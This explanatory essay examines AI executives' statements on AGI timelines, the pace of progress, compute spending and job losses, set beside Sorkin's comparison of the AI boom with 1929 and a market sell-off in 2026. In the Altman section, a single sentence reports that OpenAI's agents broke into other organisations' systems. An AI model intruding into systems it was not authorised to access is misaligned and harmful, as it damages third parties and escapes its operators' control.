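This placed the danger later than OpenAI had before. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, the company had written that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* compared the two statements. Altman had in effect split one threshold into two, using "AGI" for a nearer, milder event and attaching most of the risk to superintelligence, which would come later.

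Heath made the sharpest criticism in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, arguing that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, and that the change was convenient. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let it escape some of its obligations by declaring AGI, but not by declaring superintelligence.

The financial motive was weaker than it looked. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over seven years. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later in December 2024, The Information reported that the Microsoft contract instead required systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. Talking AGI down on a stage would not have met that requirement. From October 2025 an expert panel had to confirm any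 declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 the companies made their payments independent of technical progress. Willison considers this the end of the clause.

Altman can also reasonably argue that if abilities improve gradually, AI won't become dangerous on any single day, and precautions should follow what a system can do, whatever its makers call it. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, quotes him defending early releases by saying "we need to start while the stakes are lower". But a company that believes the worst dangers lie on the way to superintelligence should be preparing for them. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 when its two leaders left. The outline of the interview includes Altman's defense of OpenAI's general safety record but doesn't mention what happened to that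 team.

Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than "most people in the world" think, but he gave no date and did not say what a machine would have to do to qualify. The New York Times' page for the recording, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*, describes AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do", which is far more demanding than the event Altman was describing. Huang had at least given Sorkin a comparison with normal people. Altman's forecast is also hard to check because "most people in the world" have never given an estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, is probably the nearest substitute. Its combined answers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047.

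Altman was more specific a month after the Summit. *Altman* (Keegan, 2025) reports that he told Bloomberg AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and admitted that he had moved the goalposts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin of billion-dollar deals* notes that by August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

Altman later said that the forecast had more or less come true. On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, he said of AGI that "we never defined that" and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He was more careful about superintelligence, saying a system would qualify if it could do a better job as US president, or as head of a major company or large laboratory, than any person could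 even with AI's help. He has not stuck to the claim about AGI. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that he told Forbes OpenAI had "basically" built it, then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

Altman's claim about danger now looks weaker than his claim about timing. In an interview with Axios (2026) in September, shortly before Astra's release, he said that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected future releases to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". By then OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Yet his strongest claim for Astra, at a preview for customers, was that inventing new things would be "a very AGI-like thing". Serious safety problems had arrived at about the point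 where, in 2024, he had expected the world to go on mostly as before. He could reply that 2026 already belongs to the long continuation, and nobody could prove him wrong, because he never said where AGI ends and the continuation begins.

### Pichai and Bezos on the pace of progress

The wider worry at the 2024 Summit was that progress had stalled. That autumn, the leading laboratories were reportedly gaining less than they had hoped from making their models bigger. Altman told Sorkin that progress had not hit a wall. He said it depended on computing power, data and algorithms, and that a company short of one could make up for it with more of another.

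Pichai, the head of Google, sounded less sure. He said of the year ahead, "I think the progress is going to get harder." He added that the low-hanging fruit was gone and "the hill is steeper". Sorkin had opened by quoting Nadella's puzzlement that Google had not come to dominate AI after its early lead. Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and Pichai replied that he would love to compare Microsoft's own models with Google's "any day, any time", according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI's Top Leaders Share Bold Visions at This Year's DealBook Summit*.

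The New York Times' summary of the recording, *Sundar Pichai on A.I., Regulation and What’s Next for Google* (2024), reports that he said AI development "was slowing down". OODA Loop's *Google CEO* made the same claim in its headline. However, his quoted words are about difficulty, and progress can take more effort without slowing. MediaPost's *Google, OpenAI Chiefs Tout AI Innovations Next Year, Albeit More Difficult* reports that Pichai still expected a lot of progress in 2025, especially in reasoning and in carrying out a series of actions reliably.

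A week later, Pichai explained his remarks to Albergotti in *Google CEO talks about the future of AI, Waymo and quantum computing* (Albergotti, 2024). He said that companies could make early gains by spending more on computing, but that further gains would need real breakthroughs. His example was getting a model to take in two million tokens, or word fragments, at once. Albergotti said that people had misunderstood Pichai as announcing a plateau, and asked whether he meant that Google does especially well when the work gets hard. "Precisely," Pichai said. His explanation is favorable to Google, but it fits the quoted remarks better than the headlines do.

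Pichai's prediction about reasoning came true within months, as the Olympiad result showed. Only the laboratories know whether 2025 was harder for the people doing the work. Later evidence weighs against a lasting slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) used figures from OpenAI to measure how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Their error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual rules relating error to computing power would have suggested a slowdown, so something besides size was probably helping, which is roughly what Pichai said progress would need. The figures cover only one company and its own computer code, and better prediction doesn't translate directly into better work.

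Bezos made the broadest claim and the hardest one to test. He called AI a "horizontal enabling layer", comparable to electricity, according to interview notes in *AI Business & Leadership*. Economists call this a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves many industries and prompts further inventions in each. Bezos said that 95% of his work at Amazon concerned AI. The subject was a small part of the session's coverage, and the summary by The New York Times (2024) mentions only space and Trump. Amazon rents out computing power and had by then committed $8 billion to Anthropic, so it would benefit from widespread use of AI.

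Electricity is also a slower precedent for AI than it sounds. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories got their big gains in productivity only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners had at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. People have taken up AI much faster. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users when Altman spoke to Sorkin in December 2024, and 800 million by the following October. But those figures only count users, and David's factories had used electric motors for decades before they saw the big gains in productivity.

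## Questions about spending and jobs, and Sorkin's own views

Since 2025 Sorkin has repeatedly raised the concern that AI may do everything its makers promise and still earn too little, or earn it too late, to cover what they are spending. Factory owners could wait decades for electricity to pay off, but lenders to AI companies want their money back sooner.

Investors had their first big scare about AI spending on 27 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had said it could match the leading chatbots with a fraction of the chips. If that was true, its American competitors were perhaps buying far more chips than they needed. Karaian and Rennison reported in *China’s A.I. Advances Spook Big Tech Investors on Wall Street* that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% that day and that Nvidia lost 16.9%, or roughly $600 billion, of its market value.

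Amodei argued that week that the model was only "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Newcomer, a newsletter about startups, pointed out that a competitor would naturally play down the threat. But the spending that followed supported Amodei's view. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a year later that it had soared, and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the market's response a "massive overreaction". When each answer costs less, people may ask for so many more that the total bill goes up.

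Sorkin still treats the question as open. *Andrew Ross Sorkin on the Risk if AI Succeeds* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes him wondering in March whether models could become so efficient that much of the computing moves onto people's own devices and the data centres are no longer needed.

### Squawk Box and the question of who pays

By late 2025 the worry had shifted to where the money was coming from. Several of the people involved discussed this on Squawk Box, where Sorkin shares the questioning with his co-anchors. On 8 August, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman said on the programme that it was rational for the company to keep losing money for quite a while, as long as its models kept improving. A week later he told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI.

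On 6 October the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said on the programme that the market felt like October 1999, five months before the dot-com boom peaked. He expected prices to rise steeply before they fell. Huang appeared two days later and said that demand for computing had risen substantially in six months. He also acknowledged that OpenAI did not yet have the money for the equipment it planned to buy from Nvidia. Nvidia had said in September that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, so it was offering to finance its own customer.

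### Amodei's cone of uncertainty

At the Summit on 3 December 2025, Sorkin asked Amodei whether the industry was in a bubble. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei separated the technology, which he felt "really solid" about, from the economics. Sorkin also asked a question supplied by the newsletter's writer, Alex Heath, about whether AGI would need another breakthrough as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Amodei answered, "I think scaling is going to get us there." On the economics, he worried that even if AI fulfilled its promise, a company that got its timing slightly wrong could be in serious trouble.

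He explained why with Anthropic's figures. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. He did not know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion. But data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic already had to order its computing power for 2027. He called the range of possible revenues the "cone of uncertainty", because it widens the further ahead the company looks. The top of the range for 2026 was two and a half times the bottom. If 2027 were equally hard to predict, the top would be more than six times the bottom, and Anthropic would have to choose a single amount of computing power to cover that range.

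An AI company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little computing power and may go bankrupt if it buys too much. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei calling this a "real dilemma". Rapid growth makes it worse. If a company expects revenue to rise tenfold a year and that growth runs three months late, its revenue will be 44% below plan when a bill falls due.

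Amodei said Anthropic's room for error depended on its profit margins. A company that plans to spend 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing can still pay that bill if revenue is half the forecast, while one that plans to spend 80 cents can absorb a shortfall of only a fifth. Amodei said he wanted to be confident even in the "10th percentile scenario", a result he would expect to beat nine times out of ten. He thought Anthropic was safer than companies that sell mainly to consumers, because its business customers brought higher margins and steadier income. "We don't have to do any code reds," he added, a dig at Altman, who had just used that phrase to make staff concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

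He said that "some players" were "YOLOing", slang for taking a reckless gamble, from "you only live once". When Sorkin pressed him for names, he refused, but he described someone who "just likes big numbers". He was also careful about "circular deals", in which a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Anthropic had made some of these deals itself. As he described it, the supplier pays up front and the AI company pays back its share as its revenue grows. Sources gives his figure for the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre as roughly $10 billion over five years. He probably meant $10 billion a year, since Huang had told Nvidia's investors in August that a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion.

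Amodei saw nothing wrong with one such deal. He saw danger in a company signing so many that it would need to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. At that point, the supplier's sales and the customer's ability to pay depend on the same forecast, and both fail if it is wrong.

Altman had already made the opposite case. In a post on X on 6 November, he wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. He thought having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. A shortage is one side of Amodei's dilemma, and Altman had reason to fear it because Google was catching up. But OpenAI's commitments were about 70 times its revenue. In Anthropic's latest deal, it promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia invested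 in it. That purchase was three or four times Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic had other commitments too, but its ratio was still far below OpenAI's.

Amodei's uncertainty about 2026 was real. By April Anthropic was reporting annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, so a company that had planned for $20 billion would have run short of computing capacity by spring. DealBook titled the recording *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble ‘Concerns’*, which leaves out his confidence in the technology.

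Brady (2025), in *CEOs are making the business case for AI*, found that the other executives at the Summit mostly wanted to stop talking about bubbles. She wrote that Amodei made a compelling case that policymakers had to deal with job losses. In May he had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a June 2025 article for the Times, he had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked Congress to make developers publish how they test for dangers.

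Amodei was blunter about chip exports. In January 2026, as the US was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he said at Davos that this was "crazy" and a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Export limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he had a commercial interest in them, but he was criticising Nvidia, one of Anthropic's investors.

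### Borrowing in 1929 and now

Sorkin shares more of his opinions when he is a guest on other programmes. In interviews after publishing *1929*, he repeatedly compared the crash with the AI boom, though he made fewer firm claims than the headlines suggest.

| Date | What Sorkin asserted | What he asked or left open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2025 | There will be a crash | When it will come and how deep it will be |
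| 30 October 2025 | Lending outside the banks is probably his biggest concern | What could turn it into a crisis |
| November 2025 | A correction is coming, "if not worse"; AI will transform the economy in time | Who holds all the debt; whether the boom has years left |
| 13 February 2026 | AI is already changing people's lives | Whether staff whose work goes to AI agents will keep their jobs |
| March 2026 | AI's debts look somewhat safer; the riches will go to model makers and people who are already successful | Whether firms will still hire graduates; how long AI chips will last |

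The comparison depends on leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. In Conversations with Tyler's *Andrew Ross Sorkin on Market Bubbles*, recorded on 30 October, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a customer in the 1920s could hand a broker $1, borrow $10 and buy $11 of shares. By 13 November 1929 prices had fallen by half, so the shares were worth $5.50. Selling them would still leave the customer owing $4.50, which the lender wanted at once. Sorkin said this forced people to sell their shares, and often their homes, whatever they believed about the future. His ratio is the extreme case, as the economic historian Eugene White, among others, has found that by 1929 many brokers were asking for 40% or more up front.

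WNYC Studios' *Andrew Ross Sorkin on What 1929 Teaches Us About 2025* has his fullest account of the parallel. RCA, the radio company, was "the Nvidia of its time", and people were right that radio would change the world. Sorkin said that Google, Meta and Amazon were paying for data centres with real profits, and that the property, construction and energy companies around them were doing much of the borrowing. Many of those companies' loans came from private credit funds, which collect money from investors such as pension funds and lend it with little public disclosure. Banks lend to these funds, so losses could spread to the banks.

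One of his examples was weaker. He told the interviewer, David Remnick, that OpenAI had made a $100 billion commitment to Nvidia, with Nvidia providing the money, but Nvidia's finance chief said weeks later that the two companies had still not completed a definitive agreement. By March 2026 Sorkin felt better about such deals. He told Kantrowitz this was because AI companies were earning more and the largest commitments were divided into stages that nobody had to pay for all at once.

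He also cited the Harvard economist Jason Furman for the claim that US growth would be about 0.1% without data centres. The figure was for the first half of 2025 and left out all investment in computing equipment and software. Furman had warned that other parts of the economy would probably have grown faster without the AI boom.

The parallel with 1929 is weakest in how a fall in prices would spread. A private credit fund usually has its investors' money for years and cannot demand repayment the morning after a bad day, as Sorkin acknowledged to Cowen. The main borrowers now are companies, whereas in 1929 they included households with no other savings. Sorkin also calls the crash only the first domino. Bad policy followed, some 9,000 banks failed, and unemployment reached 25%. American depositors now have insurance, and the gold standard no longer limits how much money the Federal Reserve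 can create. Sorkin seems to accept much of this. GZERO Media (2025) quotes him saying "We're not going to have another 1929" and then that it was almost impossible to avoid another 1999. The comparison with 1999 is better, because telephone companies of that era went bankrupt after borrowing to lay cable that the internet did eventually need.

Cowen went further and asked whether 1929 had been a bubble at all. He said someone who bought at the peak and held for 30 years still earned about 6% a year after inflation. He argued that people should borrow to buy an asset if it really will be worth much more later. Sorkin said he felt he might be losing the debate. But Cowen had added a condition, "at least if you don't have to sell the next year", and Sorkin's argument is that borrowers do have to sell. Holding for the long term also makes more sense for houses than for AI chips, which may be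 obsolete within a few years.

### Nine agents and nine staff

Sorkin questioned AI executives about jobs on 13 February 2026, at the NBA's technology summit during All-Star weekend. His panelists were Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services, and Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft. In the transcript, the NBA's *The AI Game Changer* (2026), Sorkin quotes a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief that AI would automate most if not all white-collar tasks within 18 months.

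Simo agreed that AI could take over the core tasks of many jobs but said that people would still have to decide what to create. She had seen many companies planning to cut costs, while the best ones wanted to triple what each person produced. She expected disruption and then more jobs. Simo had earlier described managers handing the day's projects to AI agents, so Sorkin asked Garman whether nine people would still have jobs if he assigned nine agents to the work he would once have given those people.

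Garman called it a difficult question that everyone would have to answer within 18 months, preferably sooner. He saw "no chance" that every white-collar job would be automated by then, but said that every job would change and some would disappear. He gave the example of his own sales staff, who had spent at best 20% of their time with customers and might now spend 60%. He offered this as reassurance, but it also means that a third of the staff could provide the same hours with customers, so their jobs depend on customers wanting three times as much attention. Sorkin asked what "in front of customers" meant but did not raise the implication for staffing.

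Sorkin could also have followed up on Simo's remark that OpenAI used to need product managers, engineers and designers to build a product, and that she now saw individual employees doing all three jobs. Neither executive said how many jobs their own company might cut or add. The discussion moved on to whether schools should still teach writing. Ballmer doubted that they should, while Sorkin, "a professional writer", defended it as training in how to think.

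### If AI succeeds

A month later Sorkin gave his own answer. He told Kantrowitz that people who ask about another 1929 are really asking about 1932, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed. He thought the most likely way back to that was "less of a market crash and more AI". He argued that AI companies' valuations make sense only if the technology makes businesses far more productive, which means more output at lower cost, and "we are the cost". Kantrowitz replied that a production boom would create new work. Sorkin asked who would have the money to buy what it produced. His question links mass unemployment to a fall in the market, because companies cannot earn the profits investors have paid for if their customers have lost their wages.

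While promoting his book, Sorkin needed to check some contracts. ChatGPT marked one up and drafted the covering letter, which saved him a lawyer's fee of up to $1,000. Kantrowitz said that the time saved would make Sorkin more productive. "But I'm now not employing more people," Sorkin answered. He did not think mass unemployment would have to last, but he expected a painful transition, with successful people using AI agents for work they once hired staff to do.

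Economists usually answer his question about money by saying that what a company saves on wages goes to its customers as lower prices or to its owners as profit. Somebody spends or invests most of that money, so Sorkin's $1,000 did not disappear. The economic pie has also grown exponentially, though Sorkin said that historically it had not. After inflation, the American economy is about 20 times as large as in 1929, and it has more than three times as many jobs. His argument is stronger about speed, because a dismissed paralegal cannot wait 20 years for a new industry. Wealthy owners also spend a smaller share of any extra income than the people they lay off.

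Other economists doubt that AI will be productive enough to cause such a shock. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is probably too low, because he wrote before agents could do a day's programming. If he is right anyway, Sorkin's other outcome applies. Sorkin told Kantrowitz that if the technology fails to improve, "we really will have a bubble". The evidence so far is closer to Sorkin's worry about graduates than to 1932. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

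Sorkin's proposals for regulation mostly concern finance. He suggested to Cowen that limiting borrowing to two or three dollars for each dollar invested might have helped in the 1920s, and he wants audits and more disclosure from private funds that sell to the public. Cowen thought such disclosures were worth very little. In November 2025 Sorkin also called for higher taxes on inheritance and capital gains. Those taxes would fall on the people he expects AI to enrich, though he was not talking about AI when he proposed them.

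Sorkin tends to raise problems with AI itself and leave the remedies to others, as he did with Musk. He told the NBA audience that a chatbot with access to his email had accused him of putting work before family because he had sent messages from the hospital during his son's surgery. He said this was something "we all as a culture and society need to think about", and asked the panel how much they told their own chatbots.

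### The sell-off of November 2026

The correction Sorkin had predicted came about a year later. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, leaving the Nasdaq about 12% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. The 2026 Summit then took place during an even worse week. According to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), investors had hoped Anthropic's stock market debut would lift prices, but the Nasdaq ended the week down 10%.

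Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the fall as investors' judgement on how companies finance AI, the same distinction Amodei drew. Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week even though it had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled, to $115.8 billion. They fell partly because of the scandal around Huang, whom the board reinstated as chief executive on 23 November. Croucher also cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the largest American cloud companies were now spending more than their operations brought in and borrowing to cover the difference. That finding supports Sorkin's November 2025 warning about debt better than his more relaxed view four months later. It also means that borrowing has spread to the large companies he had described as funding their own spending.

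The fall is still much smaller than either of his precedents. The Nasdaq lost 78% after the dot-com peak. On 4 December it was at 24,187, roughly the same level as after the first bad day, according to *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (Xinhua, December 2026).

Three economists argued about the bubble in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), between the two bad weeks. Jared Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" because spending had outrun any plausible earnings and companies were now borrowing to sustain it. Paul Krugman recalled that the big spenders of the dot-com years captured little of the internet's eventual value. But he saw no sign today of the popular mania of the 1990s, when bars showed CNBC instead of sports, and he noted that established companies were doing most of the investing. This counts against the comparison with 1929, when brokers' offices had, in Sorkin's words,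 "sprung up like Starbucks".

Furman could argue either side. Customers can switch easily from one chatbot to another, and older models are good enough for most purposes, so it is hard to see who will earn the profits. On the other hand, even a small chance that one company takes over much of the economy could justify its price. He was also wary of calling a bubble because he had called Tesla one in April 2017, and its shares had since risen about 2,000%. Sorkin tells a similar story about Charles Merrill, the founder of Merrill Lynch, who told people to get out of the market in 1928, when prices still had about 90% to rise before the crash.
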